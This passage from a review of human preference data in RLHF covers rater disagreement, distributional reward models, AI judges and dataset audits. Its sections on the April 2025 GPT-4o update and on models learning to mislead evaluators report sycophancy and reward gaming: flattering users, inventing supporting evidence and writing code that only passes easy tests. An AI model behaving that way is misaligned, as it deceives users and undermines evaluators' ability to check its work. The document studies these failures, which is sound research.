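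Some label errors may depend on when people do the rating. If everyone on a late shift is tired, for instance, their labels may all lean towards replies that are easy to read. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) discusses changes in raters' state and proposes an audit to detect the patterns these would leave.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A 2025 update to ChatGPT showed the effect of rewarding what people like. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

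The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. For example, the main signal might score a flattering reply one point below an honest one, while user ratings score it two points above. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering reply scores 0.4 points lower overall. At 60%, it scores 0.2 points higher, so the model learns to flatter even though neither signal has changed.

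OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. Those signals included the same kind of thumbs-up data that had been used in training, so users' liking for flattery could improve both the model's reward and its test results.

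OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with and without the new reward. The update also combined several changes, including some to how the model used its memory of past conversations. Users who rate their own chats differ from paid raters who follow instructions, and probably have more reason to reward agreement. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

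### Models that learn to persuade

If raters cannot tell whether an answer is right, a model can earn approval by becoming more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems and questions about long stories. For each story question, a model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers used one reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare AI models. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

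Before and after this training, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about the stories, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
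| Stories, general preferences | 9 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14 points | 31% → 46% | up 18 points |

The models' correctness barely changed. On the story questions, they learned to invent supporting evidence and to make consistent but false arguments. On the programming tasks, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the tests people tended to write.

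In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the story experiments and found that it had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were never given the stories. Because the language model could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, the language model could learn little except persuasion.

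Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with general preferences, using a newer model and full stories for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, instead of staying flat. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text alone therefore did not cause the decline they had seen when repeating the original experiment. They did not rerun the other two experiments or repeat the study with people.

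Human evaluators still accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but this does not show that ordinary training has the same effect, because an ordinary developer would let both models read the story. The experiment is more informative about tasks where neither the model nor the people judging it can check the facts. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and note that it has already appeared in products trained on user feedback.

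### Pairs that divide raters

Some labels conflict because raters want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets previously released with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies, and four raters per pair said which reply they preferred and how strongly. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each reply from 1 to 5. The original HelpSteer2 release left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

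Zhang and colleagues call a pair of replies divergent if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divergent. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

The researchers read samples of divergent pairs and sorted them by apparent cause. A pair could have several:

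| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| An ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| A refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| A refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
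| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Safety was a common source of disagreement among raters in MultiPref. In one example, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One reply listed some, and the other said that physical discipline was not acceptable. Raters also often disagreed about which of two refusals was better, for example when one corrected the user and the other simply declined. A developer who checks only whether a model refused would miss these disagreements between refusals.

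Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not rater error, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. Their category for mistakes covers errors in the replies, such as invented facts, which some raters may have overlooked. A rater's own slip can't be detected from the text. If somebody clicked the wrong button on two replies of different lengths, the researchers could easily have attributed the conflict to length. They did not ask the raters for their reasons, and when three of the researchers sorted the same 50 pairs from each dataset, they agreed moderately (kappa of about 0.6). The samples do show that most conflicts have a reasonable explanation other than carelessness.

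### Confident scores for contested pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give two replies similar scores when raters are evenly split. Zhang and colleagues trained several models on the two datasets and tested them on 500 new pairs from each. For a model trained on HelpSteer2's combined 1-to-5 scores, the average gap between the two replies' scores was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they were strongly divided, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie.

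Training on every rater's label instead of the majority label made the scores less extreme overall, but the models still didn't distinguish pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Skywork, a leading public reward model, also gave clearly different scores to responses that most raters considered tied. On those pairs, its scores implied an average 76% chance that the higher-scored response would win, compared with 84% when raters agreed on a winner.

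If a reward model shows as large a score gap when raters disagreed about two responses as when they agreed, reinforcement learning favours the higher-scored response about as strongly in both cases. For example, suppose a third of raters consider it dangerous to answer a request. If the reward model scores the answer as far above a refusal as it would if nobody objected, the language model learns to answer just as readily.

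AI judges that compare replies directly have the same weakness. In MultiPref, a judge using a standard prompt picked a winner in 74% of contested pairs and 73% of agreed ones. When raters disagreed about whether the model should comply with a request from Anthropic's harmlessness data, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. Refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time against refusals that didn't, while blunt statements of inability lost 71%. A developer might reasonably require the model to refuse whenever any rater sees a danger, but a test scored by this judge would penalise those refusals.

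### Scores with a spread

A single score cannot distinguish indifference from disagreement. If two replies both score 3, raters may all find them equally good, or half may strongly prefer one and half the other. Distributional reward models, such as the one Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, address this by predicting a spread of scores for each reply.

The main version of Zhang and colleagues' reward model represents raters' scores for each reply as a normal distribution and predicts its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the scores of two replies differ by less than 0.5, the comparison counts as a tie. A difference of 0.5 to 1.5 counts as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the distributions so that the predicted share of each answer matches the share of raters who gave it.

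For two replies with a mean of 3 whose scores vary independently, the predictions depend on the spread:

| Standard deviation of each reply's score | Tie | Significant preference for one reply or the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76% | under 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 48% |

An ordinary reward model would score both cases identically, as ties. Zhang and colleagues also account for a rater's tendency to give similar replies similar scores. A separate version for HelpSteer2 predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5, and classifies a reply as divisive if it predicts both 1s and 5s.

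The researchers tested each model by measuring how often it rated a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. This measure, the AUROC, is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.62 | 0.58 |
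| Share of raters giving each score | – | 0.65 |

The best distributional model gained about 0.16 over an ordinary one on each dataset. Predicting the spread only slightly reduced accuracy at picking the preferred reply. The version with a mean and standard deviation was 66% accurate on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2, and the version that predicts raters' scores was 66% accurate.

An AUROC of 0.65 is still modest. Given one pair that raters agreed on and one that they disputed, the model ranks the agreed pair as more divisive about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such models as a cheaper alternative to collecting several labels for every pair. The models could help a team decide which pairs to show to more raters, but they would miss too many disputes to replace those raters where safety is at stake. Developers also need several labels per pair to train the models.

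Developers may get a more accurate reward model by keeping some contested pairs than by dropping them all. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons between summaries, chosen by how much raters agreed. The model trained on the comparisons with the lowest agreement was clearly the least accurate, but the most accurate model was trained on a mixture of high and low agreement rather than on the comparisons with the highest agreement.

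The choice of comparisons also affected what the models rewarded. The high-agreement model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with experts' ratings of factual consistency, compared with 0.35 for the mixed model. For relevance, the mixed model's correlation was higher, at 0.74 compared with 0.51. Both models learned from the same pool of raters, and these differences could arise even if every label was correct.

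## Human ratings in safety evaluations

Developers also use combined ratings to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, or safer than its predecessor. Suppose raters call 4% of a new model's replies unsafe, compared with 6% for the old one. The difference may come from the model, but it may also come from the choice of prompts or raters.

Storing only the majority label for each reply hides how much of the variation in results comes from the choice of raters. If 60% of all potential raters would call a reply unsafe, a random panel of five will label it "unsafe" 68% of the time, and two separate panels will give it different labels 43% of the time. Because the stored label is the same after a 3–2 vote as after a 5–0 vote, the developer can't tell how much of this variation more raters would remove.

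Raters' habits are harder to spot because they affect every item at once. If the same $K$ raters give harm scores to all $N$ replies, the variance of the model's average score is

$$\frac{V_{\text{items}}}{N} + \frac{V_{\text{raters}}}{K} + \frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{NK}$$

where $V_{\text{items}}$ reflects how much replies differ in harm, $V_{\text{raters}}$ how much raters differ in strictness, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ everything else. Take standard deviations of 20, 10 and 20 points, with 500 replies and five raters. The three terms are 0.8, 20 and 0.16, so the average has a standard deviation of 4.6 points. A developer who calculates it only from the scatter of the 500 replies' scores gets about 1 point, because that calculation misses the middle term. Doubling the number of replies barely helps, while doubling the number of raters cuts the 4.6 to 3.3.

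Raters' strictness matters less when the same people rate both models, since a strict rater marks both down. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested this on machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Having the same rater score all systems' translations of a text made rankings much more repeatable, and roughly doubled their stability for English to German. Using the same raters does not remove every bias, however, because a rater who dislikes disclaimers will penalise whichever model uses more of them on every item.

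Small tests also miss real differences. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a pairwise comparison needs about $2.63/\delta^2$ judgements to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, where $\delta$ is how far the true win rate is from 50%. Detecting a 56% win rate takes about 731 judgements, and detecting a 52% win rate takes about 6,600. A team that collects 500 judgements and finds no significant difference in safety has not shown that the two models are equally safe.

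### How many raters make a reliable average

The Spearman-Brown formula, published in 1910, predicts the reliability of an average of $K$ raters from the reliability $\rho_1$ of one:

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1}$$

If one rater has a reliability of 0.27, the combined ratings of three raters have a reliability of about 0.53. It takes nine raters to pass 0.75 and 25 to reach 0.90.

The formula fits real data well. Given the psychiatrists' single-rater figures of 0.087 and 0.295, it predicts the 0.22 and 0.56 reported for their averages. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine raters' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. The formula then predicts a reliability of 0.996 for their mean, which matches the measured figure.

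But the formula counts all variance that raters share as real differences between items. Suppose a harm score has a total variance of 100, of which actual safety contributes 15, a confident tone that sways all raters equally contributes 12, and individual noise contributes 73. A single rater's reliability is then (15 + 12)/100, or 0.27 again.

| Raters | Reliability of the average | Correlation with actual safety |
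|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Averaging removes the individual noise but not the effect of tone, so the correlation with actual safety never rises above 0.75.

### More items or more raters per item

A developer who can afford 1,000 ratings could have 1,000 replies rated once each, or 100 replies rated ten times each. If every rating comes from a new person, the variance of the model's average score is

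$$\frac{V_{\text{items}}}{N} + \frac{V_{\text{raters}}+V_{\text{rest}}}{NK}$$

The budget fixes $NK$, so only the first term depends on how the ratings are divided among replies. That term is smallest when as many replies as possible are rated, with one rating each.

Riley and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. Professional translators had marked errors in the output of 13 to 15 translation systems, with three raters per text. The researchers simulated many smaller studies from these ratings and measured how often a repeat study preserved the order of every pair of systems that the first had found significantly different. Rating each document once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The researchers caution that this may not hold for less expert raters, and that they studied rankings, not the absolute quality of one system.

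By contrast, Homan, Korn and colleagues found through simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could be better for detecting a difference between two models than collecting fewer responses on more items. They fitted statistical distributions to real datasets, including ratings of toxic comments, and used them to simulate responses from a pool of raters and the two models. Model A's responses followed the same distribution as people's, while Model B's followed a slightly distorted one. With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 raters per item to get a significant result on mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean response to an item and people's mean response.

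The conclusion differs mainly because of that measure. Suppose individual responses to an item have a standard deviation of 20 points. Model A's average response is right for each item, while Model B's is 10 points too high on half the items and 10 points too low on the rest. For each item, the developer collects the same number of responses from people and from each model.

| Layout | Model A's error | Model B's error | Gap, in standard errors |
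|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 1 response each | 22.6 | 24.0 | about 2 |
| 10 items, 100 responses each | 2.3 | 10.0 | about 7 |

With single responses, even the perfect model appears 23 points off, and this noise hides Model B's flaw. Riley and colleagues compared average scores across all items. Averaging cancels out the noise, but it would also cancel out Model B's flaw, so this comparison could never reveal it. Homan and colleagues also tried counting the items on which each model came closer to people's mean. For that measure, more items worked better than more raters, because small changes in an item's scores rarely change which model is closer.

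Homan and colleagues treated ratings of different items as independent, as if nobody rated more than one. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026), Pandita, Welty and colleagues instead resampled raters together with all their ratings, so that a strict rater stayed strict on every item. They simulated a worse model by randomly altering 30% of its responses. On DICES, the best number of raters per conversation for mean absolute error then rose from 40 to 100, the most they tried.

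For accuracy against the majority label, modelling raters' habits left the best number at 40. But with 5,000 ratings, it raised the p-value (the chance of seeing such a large difference between equally good models) from 0.019 to 0.045, so ignoring those habits makes results look more certain than they are. The best layout also depends on the data. On a set of social media comments, one rater per comment was best for accuracy, with or without modelling raters' habits.

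These simulations are a poor guide to finding rare failures. On DICES, mean absolute error gave a significant result with only 1,000 ratings, or ten conversations with 100 raters each. That was enough because the researchers had spread the worse model's errors at random over all items. A real model may behave well almost everywhere and fail on one kind of request. If it fails in 5% of conversations, a test of ten would contain no failures 60% of the time.

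*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) favours labelling more items over collecting more labels per item when the aim is broad coverage. In its data on emotion and dialogue, spreading labels over more items worked better than concentrating them on fewer at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was significant at 14. A second extra label on an item improved predictions less than half as much as the first extra label.

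Teams should usually pay for more items if they want to rank models by average harm or find rare failures, but they need more raters per item to check whether a model's harm scores match people's on each reply. They can also do both by having several dozen people rate a small subset, estimating from it how much raters differ, and including that variation in the margin of error for the whole test.

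### AI judges and the average rater

AI judges now supply many of the ratings, and researchers usually justify this by showing that a judge's labels match people's. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI models, is a typical case. Six people labelled 90 responses, two per response. Their labels matched the judge's 86.7% of the time, and the kappa of 0.71 was within 0.05 of the kappa between people. With only 90 responses, the margin of error on the 86.7% is about 7 points, and a harm that occurs in 5% of responses would appear only four or five times.

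Disagreement between raters limits how well any judge can match them. A judge that perfectly captured everything raters share would still correlate with the average of $K$ raters at only $\sqrt{\rho_K}$, where $\rho_K$ is the reliability of that average, because the average contains individual noise. If a single rater's reliability is 0.27, the maximum correlation is 0.73 with three raters and 0.88 with nine. A judge with a correlation of 0.7 would therefore be close to the maximum with three raters but well below it with nine.

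Comparing a model judge with an average rating can also make it look better than human raters, because an average is easier to agree with than a single person. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ratings of the notes that programmers attach to code changes. On notes that divided the six raters, GPT-4's scores for how well a note explained the reason for a change had an alpha of 0.63 with the median rating, while the raters had an alpha of only 0.40 with one another. But when each rater was compared with the median of the other five, alpha rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored between 0.50 and 0.56.

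Looking only at contested items also makes a judge seem better than it is relative to human raters. Items count as contested because those particular raters disagreed on them, which lowers the raters' agreement but not necessarily the judge's. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place on contested summaries of code, that person appeared to outperform the other raters by about as much as GPT-4-turbo had.

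Forced choices can also lead a developer to pick the wrong judge. Suppose 20% of raters consider a comment clearly toxic, 30% consider it clearly not toxic, and 50% find both answers reasonable. If the undecided raters all answer "not toxic", the comment gets 20% of votes for "toxic". A judge with the same 20/30/50 split might answer "toxic" whenever both answers are reasonable, and so give that answer 70% of the time. With a cut-off of 50%, the judge would block a comment that the human votes would let through.

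In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity. Common agreement measures selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several reasonable answers. When a dataset contains only forced choices, such a method needs assumptions about how undecided raters choose. Letting raters answer "maybe" when both answers seem reasonable would record their doubt directly.

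### Groups and harms that a good match can hide

In an early comparison on DICES, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, had GPT-4 rate the 350 conversations and compared its ratings with the share of raters who called each one unsafe. The correlation was 0.59, but that figure alone doesn't show how GPT-4 compares with individual raters. The researchers measured people against the same average, which made the comparison fair, and GPT-4 ranked at the 81st percentile.

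GPT-4's disagreements with the raters followed a pattern, however. It called 27 conversations safe that most raters called unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given innocuous advice on a sensitive subject, such as medicine or law. GPT-4 was stricter than the raters in 21 conversations, and in 15 of those the chatbot had made a biased statement or failed to object to one. GPT-4 and the raters applied different policies on advice and bias, and a developer who saw only the correlation would not know which policy GPT-4 was applying.

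GPT-4 also could not predict which of two racial groups would find a conversation less safe. The researchers had too little data to tell whether it agreed with some groups more than others.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test that developers can run separately for each group. For each item, the test draws three human ratings, replaces one with the judge's and measures how much agreement falls. By default, a judge passes if it is clear that the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%. Across 20 datasets, 18 judges using their best prompts passed in 47% of the combinations tested.

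Four judges passed on DICES when compared with the whole pool of raters. Only one of them also passed in all 13 groups, and two failed only among Latinx raters. Passing all 13 tests is demanding, since a judge with a 95% chance of passing each one would pass them all only about half the time if the results were independent. But the researchers' simulations show that pooling raters can hide a judge's disagreement with a smaller group, because a judge that follows the larger of two groups usually passes against the combined pool.

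The test is also most lenient where people disagree most. Raters' alpha on DICES is 0.20, so their disagreement is 0.80. The test allows disagreement to rise to 0.88, an alpha of 0.12. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, which DICES barely meets.

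When a harm is rare, an AI judge or human rater who labels every reply safe can agree with most human ratings yet miss every case of that harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found a similar effect between AI judges. On requests involving "operational misuse", their labels overlapped heavily but kappa was generally low, because much of the overlap came from the most common label. Agreement on violence and extremism was more meaningful, with an average kappa of 0.64 for one judge's safety labels. Reporting the share of known harmful replies that a judge catches for each type of harm would expose such gaps.

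Scoring a judge against reference labels works only if those labels identify the harm. When most raters overlook a harm, the judge is marked correct for overlooking it too and wrong for noticing it. On DICES, a judge that always matched the crowd's majority label would disagree with the experts wherever the crowd did.

### Scoring models without majority labels

Bonagiri and colleagues designed STABLEVAL to make rankings depend less on who happened to do the rating. It estimates each rater's error rates in the same way as Dawid-Skene, but does not settle on one label per reply. Each reply instead earns a credit:

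$$\text{credit}(i) = \sum_c \gamma_{ic}\,v(c)$$

Here $\gamma_{ic}$ is the Dawid-Skene probability that reply $i$ has label $c$, and $v(c)$ is the credit for that label. If a safe reply gets a credit of 1 and an unsafe one gets 0, a reply with a 64% chance of being unsafe gets 0.36. With a majority label, it would get either 0 or 1, and one changed vote could switch the result. A model's score is the average credit of its replies.

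The researchers repeatedly drew random subsets of raters and measured how much each system's rank varied:

| Dataset | Systems ranked | Variation with majority labels | Variation with STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (general answers) | 6 | 0.259 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse (abusive conversations) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (accuracy of summaries) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

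STABLEVAL was more stable than majority voting on MT-Bench, where people disagreed most, but with all the raters included, both methods put the six models in the same order. It was less stable on MSLR, which had only 39 summaries and two raters, too few to estimate error rates well. On ConvAbuse, the dataset closest to safety, the choice of method made no difference to the ranking, and the two chatbots never swapped places even though raters split on about a fifth of the items. This suggests that Bonagiri and colleagues' claim that majority scoring is unstable whenever a single vote decides an item is too strong.

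A stable ranking can also be wrong. In simulations with known answers and three labels per item, STABLEVAL's scores had a larger mean squared error (0.0057) than majority scores (0.0048). With five or more labels per item, STABLEVAL's error was slightly smaller than that of majority scores. Ordinary Dawid-Skene labels came closest to the true scores in both cases.

STABLEVAL calculates its confidence intervals by resampling replies but not raters, so a different panel of raters could move a model's score well outside its interval. The researchers also warn that the method can obscure minority views because, like Dawid-Skene, it tends to treat a few raters' consistent objections as errors.

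## Checking preference data before it is used

Developers can catch many of these problems before they train a model on the labels. The table lists the usual checks in roughly the order developers would apply them.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test and practice round | Raters who misunderstand the task | Poor judgement on cases unlike the test |
| Attention checks | Random clicking | Occasional lapses, and AI agents that follow the instructions |
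| Items with known answers | Carelessness and ignorance of the rules | Mistakes shared with whoever set the answers |
| Several raters per item | Slips, unusual raters and disputed items | Mistakes that all the raters make |
| Repeated items | Answers that change from day to day | A misreading that never changes |
| Reworded items | Answers that depend on phrasing | The same steady misreading |
| Random order of replies | A habit of choosing the first reply, which no longer favours one model | The wrong labels that this habit still produces |
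| "Tie" and "both bad" options | Forced choices between equal replies | Raters with different ideas of "bad" |
| Written reasons | Different readings of the question | Reasons that people invent afterwards or copy from a chatbot |
| Adjudication of disputed items | Slips and misapplied rules | Mistakes on which the raters agreed |
| Expert audit of random items | Mistakes common among ordinary raters | Mistakes common among experts |
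| Published documentation | Nothing by itself, but outsiders can look for problems | Whatever the developer leaves out |

### Screening raters and repeating items

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends practice rounds in which raters can ask questions, and a small pilot to find out whether disagreements come from mistakes, unclear rules or differences of opinion. It also recommends keeping tasks short because tired raters make more errors.

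Attention checks are easy to add, but they are a weak filter for careless raters. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, put three in every batch of 30 posts. Each check told raters which label to choose, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two of the three. A rater who read only half of the posts, and failed every check in the other half, would still have an even chance of staying in the data.

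Items with known answers test judgement as well as attention, but often only on easy cases. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used four test questions drawn from examples on which earlier raters had agreed strongly. Such questions are a sensible check that raters understand the categories. But a rater who is right about 98% of obvious items and only 40% of subtle harms would still get at least nine out of ten obvious items right 98% of the time. A safety team should also include hard items, with answers that specialists have explained.

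Overlapping assignments and repeated items are most useful together. If raters agree with themselves on 90% of repeated pairs but with one another on only 65%, most of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between raters, and adding a third rater won't resolve it. If both figures are near 65%, the answers are mostly unstable, and combining more of them should help. Few developers plan repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to search public datasets for accidental ones. A repeat has to come late enough that the rater has forgotten the first showing.

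Randomising the order of replies keeps raters' bias towards the first one from consistently helping one model, though it does not remove the bias. If a rater picks the left-hand reply without reading on 10% of pairs, and a new model's replies always appear on the left, the new model wins those pairs regardless of quality. With random placement, the same habit flips about 5% of labels, and more data can outweigh those errors.

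In adjudication, a senior rater or a discussion usually settles the disputed items. If all the raters make the same mistake on an item, it never reaches adjudication, so an audit also has to sample undisputed items.

### Agreement by private convention

Showing a rater the same item twice can't reveal that they always take "safer" to mean "less upsetting". Showing the item to several raters reveals this only if the others read the word differently. Developers train raters partly to prevent such misreadings, but training that aims for high agreement can also give all the raters the same misreading.

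Kraus and Kroll describe a UCLA project whose researchers worked hard to label violence on television consistently. Their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Agreement on the labels was high, but few viewers would have recognised them as a measure of violence.

Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, recorded how such conventions form. Six pairs of researchers each wrote guidelines for scoring chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. All six started from the same one-sentence definitions. Two of the pairs scored 50 replies separately, discussed their differences and rescored them until their average kappa reached 0.7, then repeated the process with new replies.

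Both pairs reached the target, but on all three qualities members agreed more with their partners than with the other pair. The pairs had settled on different rules. One judged information content by how specific a reply was, and the other by its length and factual correctness. A long, vague reply would score low under the first rule and could score high under the second, even though each pair could report reliable labels.

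Some of that reliability probably came from memory, since the members had just discussed the 50 replies they were scoring. Agreement dropped when they moved to new replies, and the four pairs that never scored the same replies twice did not reach 0.7.

The conventions also did not transfer well to other people. Lee and colleagues selected crowdworkers whose pilot scores agreed with the researchers' at a kappa above 0.7, then gave them the written guidelines. On the main task, workers using the first pair's guidelines agreed with one another on information content at a kappa of only 0.09. Across the four pairs that did not repeat items, workers' average kappa for humanlikeness was 0.37 when they used the same guidelines and 0.22 when they used different ones. For appropriateness, where all the pairs had written similar rules, the figures were 0.42 and 0.38.

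High agreement reached after long discussion needs a second test. For *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers classified the human values in 6,501 preferences from Anthropic's 2022 data. After several rounds of discussion, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 on 200 of the preferences. This is strong evidence that these five people could apply their categories in the same way. A second team that missed the discussions would have to apply the categories to test whether the written descriptions are enough on their own.

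### An audit of Anthropic's 2022 data

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), Yeh, Tao and colleagues audited Anthropic's 2022 dataset using eight public reward models with high scores on RewardBench. Each model scored both replies in a pair, and counted as agreeing with the original rater if it gave the rater's choice the higher score.

| Reward models that agreed with the label | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs | All pairs |
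|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 6.8% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 30.9% | 14.2% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 38.7% | 36.6% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 22.3% | 42.4% | 37.1% |

Most of the models opposed the label in 39% of harmlessness pairs and 21% of helpfulness pairs.

To find out why, three people reviewed 160 pairs, 40 from each row. For each pair, they judged whether the chosen reply was better, the rejected one was better, both were good or both were bad, and explained their answer. Like Anthropic's raters, they used their own sense of what was harmful or helpful. The reviewers' agreement with one another was fair to moderate. They supported the original label more often when more of the reward models' scores matched it, so the models' vote was at least a rough guide to these reviewers' judgements.

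Yeh and colleagues then looked for the causes of three kinds of problem. Each column adds up to 100%.

| Cause | No model agreed, and reviewers also rejected the label | Reviewers called both replies bad | Reviewers disagreed with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original rater made a plain mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| The request was a matter of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| People used different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
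| People drew the line in different places | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both replies gave harmful advice | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both replies were false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

In one case, the rater clearly made a mistake. A user who liked board games asked for other ideas for a date, and the rater chose a reply that offered more board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. In another case, a user wanted help creating a fake identity online, and reviewers disagreed about whether a reply explaining how to change the name and phone number on an account was harmless.

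"Both are bad" was a common verdict on harmlessness pairs, especially in the two middle rows of the first table. In some pairs, both replies gave a usable way to kill birds or cheat in an exam. Anthropic's raters could not choose "both are bad", and their labels do not show that a refusal would have been better than either reply.

In Yeh and colleagues' table, the 64% is the share of examined cases that were human mistakes, among pairs whose label no model supported. At one point they instead describe it as the share of all human mistakes that fall in this group. They examined only cases where the reviewers also rejected the label. Even if 64% of the whole group were mistakes, that would be less than 5% of the dataset, much less than the 26% of labels that most models opposed. Plain mistakes in the other groups would add to this, but the review did not count them all.

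### What HH-Clean gained

The researchers built a cleaned dataset, HH-Clean, by flipping the labels that all eight models opposed, removing the harmlessness pairs whose labels only one to three models supported, and keeping the rest. They then used DPO to train one copy of Llama-3-8B on HH-Clean and another on the original data. On 100 prompts, GPT-4o rated the HH-Clean model's reply as better or equal 77% of the time. The average score from a ninth reward model rose from 5.30 to 7.32.

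Those are large gains, but the 77% includes ties. The second result also casts doubt on the careful treatment of causes. A cruder method scored 7.40 by flipping every label that most models opposed, even for pairs in which both replies were bad and neither order is right. A method that ignores the causes should not win if the score measures label quality, but it easily could if the score measures how closely a model's replies resemble the replies that reward models score highly.

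Yeh and colleagues also report that the model trained on HH-Clean predicted preferences with 83% accuracy, compared with 72% for the model trained on the original dataset. They appear to have tested each model on its own version of the test set. Removing disputed pairs makes a test easier, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the training labels.

The judges are the audit's main weakness. Yeh and colleagues argue that models trained on the dataset under audit would inherit its errors. Yet according to their appendix, at least five of the eight judges had been trained on Anthropic's 2022 data. Six had also been trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset with labels from GPT-4, and GPT-4o then judged the model trained on the cleaned data. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, the eight judges' accuracy ranged from 51% to 77%, where guessing would achieve 50%. The researchers acknowledge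 that their judges may not match true human preferences.

This overlap could distort the result in either direction. Judges that learned from the original labels may repeat the mistakes in them and so fail to detect them, but judges with a shared taste may also all disagree with a reasonable label, which would then be wrongly counted as an error.

### Every noise rate has a standard behind it

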